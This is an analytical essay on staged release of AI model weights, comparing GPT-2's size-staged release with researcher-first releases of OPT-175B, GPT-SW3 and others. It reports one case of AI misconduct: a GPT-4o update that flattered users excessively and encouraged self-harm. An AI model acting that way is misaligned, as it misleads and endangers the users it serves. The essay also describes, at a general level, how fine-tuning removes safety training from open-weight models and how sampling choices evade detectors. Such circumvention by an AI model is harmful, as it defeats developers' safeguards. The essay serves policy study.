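# Releasing AI model weights to researchers first, or in growing sizes: what each kind of staged release reveals

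## What does it mean to release model weights in stages?

In a staged release, a developer publishes an AI model in steps instead of all at once. The practice got its name in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. For each size, OpenAI published the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer who is unsure about a model may want to learn from a more limited release first.

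### What a holder of the weights can do

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and its weights determine the output. In its 2024 report on open models, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, describes weights as numerical values that a model acquires in training from a great many examples. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of these values, or parameters, and OPT-175B, which Meta presented in 2022, has 175 billion. Weights are data, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if the licence restricts their use. The alternative is hosted access, in which users send requests to a computer that the developer or a provider controls, without receiving the weights.

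Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so open weights give poorer groups a starting point they could not afford to build. Anyone with the weights can also study the model's internals and run it on their own machines, without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

People who have the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A group may use it to teach a model a language that the developer neglected. But people with the weights can also remove safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, sit outside the model, and they can simply not run them. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and these are not much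 more durable because fine-tuning can undo that training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that harden a model against tampering. When people other than the inventors attacked, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

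Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a single professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Hardware is some obstacle to running the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a big Meta model, on one's own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing $200,000 or more. But people can rent such machines, and small models distilled from large ones run on a personal computer.

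A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, can delete its copy of a file, but people who have already downloaded the file keep their copies and can share them. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could remove it.

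The developer also cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, because it runs on someone else's machine. A company that hosts a model can see the requests, look for abuse and close accounts. NTIA acknowledges that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands for removal may have some effect.

A decision to release weights should consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. This is hard to judge in advance because researchers mostly measure capabilities on models that are already out, as NTIA observed. Evidence that would have justified holding a model back may therefore arrive only after its release. A staged release tries to get some of that evidence earlier, by first giving the weights only to researchers or releasing a smaller model.

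### Two ways to divide a release

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing a small, weak version to everyone first and larger ones later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November, according to the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

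A developer can also stage a release by audience, giving the same model to a selected group first and to the public later. The people and organisations that pass the developer's check are vetted recipients. During the research stage, only they should hold the weights. The public stage begins when the developer lets anyone download them. The Swedish centre AI Sweden released GPT-SW3, a family of models for the Nordic languages, this way. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers checked applications by hand and gave the weights to people and organisations in Nordic language technology who wanted them for research. About six months later, the developers opened the weights to everyone.

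In staging by size, a developer releases larger and larger versions of a model to the public. Spammers who might misuse the largest version can already download the smallest, but it is a weaker tool. A few months with no sign of misuse could mean that nobody wants to misuse such models, or that this one was not good enough to bother with, so the developer has to extrapolate from small models to large ones. In staging by audience, the developer first gives selected people the same weights that the public will get later. It chose them partly because they seemed unlikely to misuse the model, so it has to extrapolate from trusted people to everybody.

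Real releases mix the two. While the public had only small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI gave partner institutions early access to larger ones under a non-commercial agreement, through an interface for sampling text, or both. Meta's OPT is harder to classify. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a release in which anyone could download the versions of up to 66 billion parameters, while OPT-175B was available only to researchers who applied. Meta announced both arrangements together and gave no date for opening the largest model to the public, so if this was a staged release at all, it was staged by audience for OPT-175B rather than by model size.

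### What the early steps are for

OpenAI wanted time between sizes to analyze risks, so that findings from one model could inform what it did with the next. AI Sweden wanted reports of flaws before it decided on open release, and it released the model openly after six months in which, by its own account, no significant flaws were found. Both used stages to gather evidence. That purpose justifies a delay only if some finding could change the next step and early users are able to discover it.

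Faults are also easier to fix before the weights are public. A host can fix the model for every user at once, but a fix to an open model reaches only the users who switch to the new version. Casper and colleagues therefore see partial access as a time to refine safeguards as well as to watch for unexpected uses.

A recent example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI presented on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the company said the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed hardening. By Z.AI's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, hosted access followed, and Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*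 (2026), from the Italian outlet ilsoftware.it, reports the company's statement that the two weeks were for safety evaluation and hardening.

Tse and colleagues cite this release as a good example of matching the channel to the risk. Three contributors to their framework work at Z.AI, so their judgment is not independent. If the hardening consisted of further safety training, anyone with the weights could try to remove it by fine-tuning, as with any other safety training.

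A delay can also be useful even if the early release reveals nothing, because it gives people time to prepare. OpenAI hoped that researchers would use the months to work on countermeasures and that the public would get used to trusting text a little less. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the small first GPT-2 as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The delay ends early if the weights leak, meaning they spread beyond approved recipients before the developer has released them, or if someone else replicates the model by training an equivalent one. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could reproduce GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released the rest.

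Meta said it limited access to OPT-175B for a different reason, so that early work would go into measuring the model's limitations before broader commercial use began. That aim has more to do with steering the first users than with learning from them.

Whatever the purpose, someone has to choose who gets access first, and a developer that chooses its own testers can drop those who publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly to remove this pressure on testers and partly to bring in a wider range of uses.

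Stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years. GPT-2's nine months and GPT-SW3's six fit that estimate. GLM-5.3's two weeks do not really fit, though a narrow test of hacking ability may well take less time than a study of social effects.

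### How the term widened

In 2019 "staged release" meant publishing weaker downloadable models before the strongest one. The term has since broadened. Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later made gradual or staged release one of six levels between a fully closed system and a fully open one. She included both GPT-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion in that level. Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, offered a hosted version before releasing the weights, so its stages differed in the kind of access people had rather than in model size.

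NTIA's report defines staged release as the gradual release of information and components, with time at each stage for safety research and for risks to appear before access expands. The definition doesn't mention model size. The report gives releasing weights to vetted researchers but not to the public as an example of "structured access", meaning different levels of access for different people at different times. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with research papers rather than a working model, moves on to an interface for using the system, and ends with the weights. Casper and colleagues include arrangements in which users hold only part of a model, or a copy that runs only on particular hardware.

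People now also use "staged release" for models whose weights the developer never plans to publish. The term has no precise definition in that case, but it roughly means that the developer first limits the model to a few users, or leaves out features such as fine-tuning, and fixes the problems that arise before expanding access.

The reasoning resembles that of 2019, but the last step differs. A developer can restrict hosted access again after opening it too far, but cannot take back published weights. Success with a hosted product is therefore weak evidence about releasing weights. GPT-2 is also a weak precedent for giving one finished model to vetted researchers, because OpenAI mainly changed the model from step to step.

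### Five releases compared

Not all of these developers reached a public stage, and the public can sometimes obtain weights that the developer did not release to them. Ekgren and colleagues list both OPT-175B and LLaMA, the family of language models that Meta offered to researchers in early 2023, as open, by which they mean that the weights can be downloaded. But LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, so their availability does not show that Meta ever began a public stage. Zhang and colleagues offered researchers access to OPT-175B on request and mentioned broader deployment only as a later step. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked, 12 days after the hosted release according to Solaiman, and Stability AI also released them publicly.

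| Model and developer | What the developer staged | Who came first | Did the developer itself open the withheld weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Size, in four steps | The public, with the smallest model; partners had early access to larger ones | Yes, every size by November 2019 |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | Audience, with smaller models open from the start | Researchers who applied | Not confirmed; Meta announced no public stage at the launch |
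| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Audience, with hosted access before open weights | Users of the hosted version and selected researchers | Yes, in August 2022 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Audience | Researchers who applied | Not confirmed; the weights leaked in March 2023 |
| GPT-SW3 (AI Sweden) | Audience | Nordic applicants with a research purpose | Yes, after about six months |

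## What did releasing GPT-2 in growing sizes show?

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and by early 2019 the largest version could write a made-up news story several paragraphs long, though it often needed a few tries. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes how OpenAI came to hold the model back and how other researchers responded. It is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including some who worked at OpenAI.

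### Four releases in nine months

During 2018, OpenAI's staff tried out GPT-2 and were unsure how much to worry about it. A senior staff member recalled people telling him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Over the winter he generated fake news about Brexit on his laptop and posted samples to colleagues, taking care not to pick only the best. His colleagues grew more alarmed.

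He and a member of the policy team also told Shevlane that holding the model back was partly symbolic. They expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to a different way of publishing before those models arrived. They were in some hurry because Google researchers had just named long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model, and OpenAI did not expect Google to be cautious about releasing it.

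On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained GPT-2 model because of concerns about malicious use. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, for researchers to experiment with, and withheld the training data and training code. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not promise any larger models. People who downloaded the small model in February therefore could not have known that it was the first of four, and OpenAI may not have known either.

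OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter model and said it would release the GPT-2 family gradually to leave time for study between releases. It also published a collection of texts from the larger models and a simple detector, which let outsiders work on recognising GPT-2's writing without having the larger models themselves.

In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI's staff had found several useful applications and no attempts at malicious use, and they judged that release would do more good than harm. Research on how convincing the text was had made them more cautious in general. In its post that month, OpenAI said it planned to release the last model within a few months, but that a research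 partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. It did not say how bad either would have to be.

Neither stopped OpenAI from publishing the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI reasoned that the model's output was only slightly more credible than that of the previous size, and that the weights would help people working on detection. Other groups had released larger models since August, so holding back the full model would no longer have kept much from anyone. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

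### The partners who had the larger models

OpenAI also staged GPT-2 by audience, offering the two largest versions to selected institutions from May. By August it had four partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people fall for disinformation written by a model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. A group at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text stays detectable after someone fine-tunes the model on a specialised subject.

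OpenAI had to approve each project. The non-commercial agreement barred partners from using the model outside the agreed project or passing it on, according to Shevlane. OpenAI published the agreement in August so that other organisations could use it as a template. Some partners received the model itself and others only the interface.

Access through a demonstration page was too limited for some technical research. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington asked for access while planning research on machine-written disinformation. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them only the second- or third-largest model, through a demonstration page that gave them no control over sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and sampling is the separate procedure that picks one. OpenAI's procedure picked only from a fixed number of the most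 likely words, perhaps the top 100. Text made this way contains no really surprising words, so a detector can spot it easily. Zellers's team wanted to try sampling methods that produce text that is harder to detect, as a competent propagandist would, but the page didn't allow it.

### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, researchers at Cornell, showed people news articles by GPT-2 and real ones from the *New York Times*. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically selected some to show readers, as a disinformation operation might. The 72% therefore reflects the combined work of the model and a human editor. That is probably the right measure for an influence campaign, but it likely overstates how credible the articles would be without an editor.

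Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of texts from different sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Each of these models is about twice the size of the one before, and the first doubling added 0.65 points while the second added 0.19.

Middlebury's researchers tested what someone promoting an ideology could do by modifying GPT-2. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or would do better with GPT-2 than with human volunteers. They also found that automatic detectors performed poorly on the fine-tuned output,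 although the detectors' results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a model.

OpenAI did the best-known detection work itself. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector recognised about 95% of the GPT-2 text. OpenAI did not think this was good enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%.

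The last few percentage points of a detector's accuracy matter. Suppose a website receives a million posts, a model wrote 10,000 of them, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI found larger models' output harder to classify. Training the detector on that output helped, which was a reason to give detection researchers the larger models.

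OpenAI probed GPT-2 for stereotypes about gender, race and religion, and used the results to write a short document warning users of the model's limits. OpenAI did not consider these probes comprehensive.

### What OpenAI learned from watching the public

None of the findings above came from watching how the public used the small models. Cornell's last comparison required someone to have the full model before the public did. If OpenAI had released nothing in May or August and given all four sizes to the partners, it could have obtained the same credibility scores.

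OpenAI learned from public use mainly about applications that people were happy to show. A company called DeepTabNine built a code-completion tool on GPT-2. Adam King set up a website where anyone could type a sentence and have the model continue it. Others used the models to help with grammar or to build systems that answer medical questions. Outside researchers also began working on detection without any agreement with OpenAI.

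OpenAI had a similar experience with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, which it also released in stages, in 2021. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that OpenAI had worried about surveillance when it published CLIP. Users then found that they could pair it with an image generator and steer its pictures towards a written description, a use that had not been high on OpenAI's list. Public release seems good at revealing unexpected uses like this one, since the people who find them want to show others what they have made.

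Malicious use is harder to see because people who try it have reason to hide it. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It had not found code or instructions for using the model this way, or any actual cases, and summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse".

The licence for the first model asked users to act responsibly and to label the model's text as synthetic, but Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce it. OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies, so it had to rely on what people posted in public or told its staff. It would probably have noticed spammers openly trading GPT-2 tools, so the finding is evidence against that kind of misuse, but it is very weak evidence against misuse by a competent group working quietly. OpenAI had considered such groups. When its policy head, Jack Clark, explained the risks to a student that summer, he brought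 up Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea.

The detection results weaken the finding further. If a detector is too unreliable to judge posts without human help, nobody can use it to count GPT-2's writing across the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and it thought misuse would become more likely once models wrote more reliably and coherently.

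### From the findings to full release

OpenAI justified releasing the full model mostly by arguing that it would add little risk. The 774-million-parameter model was already public, and people found the full model's text only slightly more credible. This is a reasonable use of the credibility scores, and the clearest case in the staged release of evidence affecting a decision. OpenAI wrote that the result made it "more inclined" to release the full model.

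The argument has two weaknesses. It is based only on credibility, which is just one of the things a propagandist would care about. It also relies on an average score, which doesn't measure how many bad drafts a person has to discard or how easily they can keep the model on a particular message. A model that produced equally credible articles with half the discarded drafts would get the same score but be more useful to a propagandist.

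The comparison also depends on OpenAI's earlier releases. Measured against the 355-million model, the full model gained 0.84 points, which looks less negligible than 0.19. A developer that takes small enough steps could justify each release by comparing it with the last, and end up releasing a model it would never have released all at once. I don't think that happened with GPT-2, given how little harm anyone found, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented it.

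### Other groups built their own

GPT-2 was a poor candidate for a delay because it was easy to replicate. Its methods were already in the literature, its training text came from the public internet, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at about $25,000 to $50,000. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. The true number was probably higher, since companies were reluctant to talk about unreleased systems and OpenAI often did not know whom to ask.

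| When in 2019 | Who | What they built | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a news generator with versions up to the size of the full GPT-2 | Smaller versions, training code and detectors; the largest version in September |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | An announcement, but not the large model |
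| June | Researchers at Facebook and Harvard | A model with 1.4 billion parameters | A paper on detection, without the model |
| By August | AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | HAIM, a text generator | Only a version with 345 million parameters |
| August | NVIDIA, the chip maker | Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters | Training code, without the weights |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University | A copy with 1.5 billion parameters | The weights |
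| September | Salesforce, a software company | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | The weights |

Many of these groups held something back. Hugging Face, which had trained its own version, said in May that it would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought about the question. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to the senior OpenAI staff member. Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to hold back than universities did, because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about such things.

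The case of Grover shows how hard it is to decide whether a group was cooperating. Zellers's team kept its largest generator from the public, as OpenAI had, but emailed it to researchers who asked, after Zellers checked them by searching for their names online. The team also published all the code needed to train such a model. A Grover model did not necessarily pose the same risk as a GPT-2 model of the same size. Grover was better at writing fake news because its users could specify a headline and a web address for the article, and in the team's tests, people trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by humans.

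Leahy came close to ending the delay in June. He had spent roughly 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him, and announced that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Clark explained the possible misuse but did not quite persuade him. Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it mattered more to establish a habit of caution before stronger models arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept back his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

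Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. On standard tests of predicting text, their copy generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but wasted most of it on further attempts after the first had produced their best model. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000.

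Google also had a commercial reason to be generous. It rents out its own type of AI chip, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good advertising because, for a while, such a model was much easier to train on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA then published code that made it easy to train one on NVIDIA chips too. Both companies gained from more people training large models, regardless of OpenAI's release schedule.

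OpenAI's restrictions also prompted some of the replication. Zellers's group built Grover after concluding that the access on offer was not enough for its research. Gokaslan and Cohen originally wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access either. Neither they nor the Salesforce team contacted OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. Wider access under an agreement might have removed some people's reason to build a copy, though each additional recipient could also have leaked the model.

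### What critics and defenders made of it

Shevlane calls the release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could download something similar to the full GPT-2. Many groups cooperated, but this couldn't last because too many were able to replicate the model.

The dispute over whether to release the full model had begun within days of the first announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model, mainly because few people had argued that side carefully. It did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have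 released it.

Cohen thought withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best available tools for identifying their own output. Zellers made the same case with Grover, whose generator his team turned into a detector. One researcher whom Shevlane interviewed was unconvinced, and compared the argument to expecting that giving everyone early nuclear technology would have led to good defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane is also sceptical, because he thinks even an accurate detector helps only if websites pay to run it and readers care about the result. Still, he accepts that OpenAI's scheme was weaker because it gave outside researchers so little to work with. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

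Other critics objected to the claim that GPT-2 was special, since AI research mostly advances in small steps. One researcher mocked the idea that a slightly better score on a standard test had made a model dangerous. Shevlane points out that having to show GPT-2 was new led OpenAI to concentrate on text generation, where the model was clearly ahead. OpenAI had less reason to discuss uses such as the surveillance of written messages, for which existing models were about as good.

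Some people who doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 was beneficial still liked the precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might give later projects an alternative. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profits to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Clark argued in its defence that AI developers would one day need historical examples of handling risky research, and that somebody had to create them.

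In 2020, OpenAI offered hosted access to GPT-3, its next and far larger language model, instead of releasing it in growing sizes. A member of its policy team described this to Shevlane as following up on "unfinished business from GPT-2".

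## What happened when OPT-175B, GPT-SW3 and AlphaFold 3 went to researchers first?

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so outside researchers could not examine how the model worked. Meta trained OPT-175B partly to change that, largely copying GPT-3's design and size. AI Sweden later gave researchers GPT-SW3, and Google DeepMind gave them AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules. All three developers shared the full model but made very different demands on recipients.

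### OPT-175B: hundreds of recipients and no public stage

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. Academics, industry research laboratories and people working in government or civil society could apply for access. Meta AI wrote in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that it chose a non-commercial licence to prevent misuse and keep the focus on research. Meta immediately released the versions with up to 30 billion parameters to everyone, and promised to do the same with the 66-billion-parameter version soon. The Decoder wrote in *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* that the release would also benefit Meta by appealing to young AI scientists, who were in short supply.

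The same licence covered every size, so people who downloaded the 30-billion-parameter model had the same legal duties as those who received the largest one. However, Meta reviewed applications for the largest model before granting access. Recipients also needed powerful hardware, since Meta's code ran the full model on 16 NVIDIA V100 processors.

Meta's staff reviewed each application by hand. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), they gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address from a university or industry research laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. The staff checked that the information was consistent and accurate before sending a download link.

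By 26 July, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested access. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories. These figures don't give a rejection rate, because Meta was letting people in gradually, so some applicants were probably still waiting, and several requests may have come from the same university. Meta received more than 50 requests on an average day, so it probably did little more than check that applicants were who they claimed to be and had a plausible project.

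Asking applicants for a university address and a list of publications may have kept out casual misusers, since these are harder to fake than a research plan. It also gave lower priority to independent security researchers and students without publications.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) limited recipients to non-commercial research. It banned military and nuclear uses, surveillance (including research relating to it), the processing of biometric data and anything illegal. A recipient who tested how well OPT-175B could pick out dissidents from intercepted messages might therefore have broken the licence, even though a developer would want to know the result before releasing the model more widely.

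Meta could end a licence at any time by giving notice. The agreement did not explicitly require recipients to delete the weights afterwards, and it did not require them to report their findings to Meta. Recipients could distribute the software for non-commercial research if they attached the licence, though they could not sublicense it. That wording makes sense for the small models, which anyone could download anyway, but it seems surprisingly loose for a model that Meta sent out only after screening.

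In July, Meta AI listed eleven kinds of work for which people had requested the model. They included answering scientific questions, designing proteins, proving theorems, inventing compression algorithms and translating languages that have little training text. Only two, moderating online platforms and analysing bias in survey interviews, relate even loosely to a social harm. Even these seem to use the model as a tool rather than study what a malicious person could do with it.

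Meta chose which projects to list, and the list describes only plans, so it doesn't show how much of the recipients' later published research dealt with misuse. It does suggest that a developer that lets applicants choose their own subjects may get little research on misuse. All four of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had worked on possible harms or detection. Meta had more than 150 times as many recipients, and none of the projects it listed was about misuse.

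Meta had already found many of the model's faults itself. When Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B 10,000 prompts, its continuations were more toxic than those of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to their opposites, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2, where higher scores mean more bias. The researchers suspected that Reddit conversations in the training data were part of the cause. The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because they could test it only through OpenAI's interface, which might have added safety controls.

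Meta's researchers also considered it trivial to find prompts that brought out toxic text. They knew of methods to reduce the problem but didn't apply them, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. A recipient who reported toxic output would therefore have told Meta little that it hadn't already published. These tests did not show whether anyone could use such output to do real damage, which was harder to determine.

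Researchers who received OPT-175B could compare it with the smaller versions, which Meta had released partly so that researchers could study the effect of size. They could have measured how much more convincing its propaganda was than the 66-billion-parameter model's, much as the Cornell researchers did for GPT-2. That would have been direct evidence of how much risk opening the largest model would add.

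Meta said in July that it would use researchers' feedback to refine its release strategy before considering access beyond research. It did not say what feedback would lead it to open the model, and no public release seems to have followed. In June 2026, the introduction to Meta's OPT code, as reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Metaseq*, still listed only the versions from 125 million to 66 billion parameters as available on Hugging Face. This evidence is indirect, but Meta would probably have updated the introduction if it had released the largest model publicly.

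OPT-175B's weights apparently didn't leak either. A Vice report, reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called the LLaMA leak of March 2023 the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. By then, outside researchers had been receiving OPT-175B for up to ten months. A copy may have spread without reporters noticing, but nobody seems to have posted one where the public could easily find it.

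Restricting access to OPT-175B soon achieved less, because anyone who just wanted a language model of that size no longer needed Meta's approval. Ekgren and colleagues list BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, among the models whose weights people can download.

### GPT-SW3: a research stage that led to open release

AI Sweden planned from the start to make GPT-SW3 available to every sector in Sweden that might need it. In *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* (January 2023), Gillblad explained that AI Sweden would share the models with a limited group first because people might use them to write hateful or misleading text, and because the models might contain private information and biases from their training data. He thought the only way to learn how to deal with such problems was to experiment on real tasks and share the results.

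Applicants for GPT-SW3 had to commit to avoid harmful uses and to share what they learned with AI Sweden and the wider community. Meta's licence for OPT-175B had no comparable sharing requirement. Applicants who passed AI Sweden's manual check also had to follow a slightly modified version of the Responsible AI License from BigScience, the project behind BLOOM.

Releasing GPT-SW3 only to Nordic researchers at first made sense because no suitable tests existed for generative models in Nordic languages. Ekgren and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Nordic and English text and how well it answered standard English test questions. Neither measurement would show whether it insulted people in Icelandic, but native speakers might notice this within an afternoon.

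The developers had also trained the models in ascending order of size, which helped them find a problem before training the large ones. The small models kept changing the subject in the middle of a text because a script had failed to mark where one training document ended and the next began. The developers fixed the script early. A small model can reveal this kind of fault because every size learns from the same data, but it is less helpful for discovering what only the largest model can do.

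AI Sweden concluded that the research stage "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects". Sahlgren (2023) wrote in *Open release of GPT-SW3* that user feedback had made an open release the natural next step. AI Sweden then published the weights under a slightly modified Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone change and share the models and build commercial products with them.

Neither the paper nor the two posts give the number of recipients, the questions AI Sweden asked them or any of their answers, so the result is hard to interpret. It would be impressive if fifty groups had tried and failed to make GPT-SW3 write usable propaganda, but the developers could have written the same sentence if five groups had used it to sort documents and noticed nothing odd.

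Gillblad expected the models to contain biases, and it would be surprising if nobody had found any. When the developers said they had heard of nothing "significant", they presumably meant nothing bad enough to stop the release, but they didn't say how bad that would have to be. OpenAI hadn't said so for GPT-2 either.

Even the length of the stage is uncertain. Gillblad invited applications on 23 January and Sahlgren's announcement came almost ten months later, on 16 November, but the paper gives the restricted period as about six months. Those six months may start from the first approvals, or exclude the time AI Sweden needed to prepare the open release.

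The public may also have received models that the first recipients never tested. In November, AI Sweden released versions further trained to follow instructions using Dolly, a set of example instructions and answers. Dolly came out in April 2023, so those versions can't have been ready when the research stage was announced. Recipients might have received them later, but AI Sweden didn't mention this in its posts. This matters because a model that follows instructions is easier to use for almost anything, including misuse.

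AI Sweden did publish one thing it learned from users. In a separate validation project, organisations from all parts of society tried the models on practical tasks, and many needed a model they could modify and run on their own machines. That need is a good argument for open weights, but it isn't evidence about the flaws that the research stage was supposed to find.

The developers were not neutral judges of the result. They considered the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models greatly exaggerated, and worried more about a few companies controlling the technology. With these views, they would probably have needed strong evidence to cancel an open release. Their conclusion may still be right, but it would have been easier to trust if they had published the feedback.

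There were other reasons to think that opening GPT-SW3 would do little harm. Its largest version, with 40 billion parameters, averaged 0.497 on thirteen English tests, compared with 0.516 for GPT-3. It predicted Swedish, Danish and Norwegian text better than the other open models in the developers' comparison, so any added risk was probably greatest in those languages. But the developers conceded that large companies' models were often superior even in those languages. Whatever the first recipients found, a Swedish propagandist who could use one of those models had little reason to wait for GPT-SW3.

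### AlphaFold 3: access for academics, with no end date

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the complexes they form with other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. When they presented the model in 2024, they offered it to the public only through a website.

*AlphaFold 3 Angst*, in the trade magazine GEN, reports that researchers objected because they could not reproduce AlphaFold 3's results without the code. They also objected that the website let them combine proteins only with molecules from a fixed list, which ruled out most new drug candidates. DeepMind quickly promised a more open version within half a year, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, Human Progress' extract from a *Nature* report. On 11 November 2024, DeepMind published the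 code and began giving the weights to academics on request.

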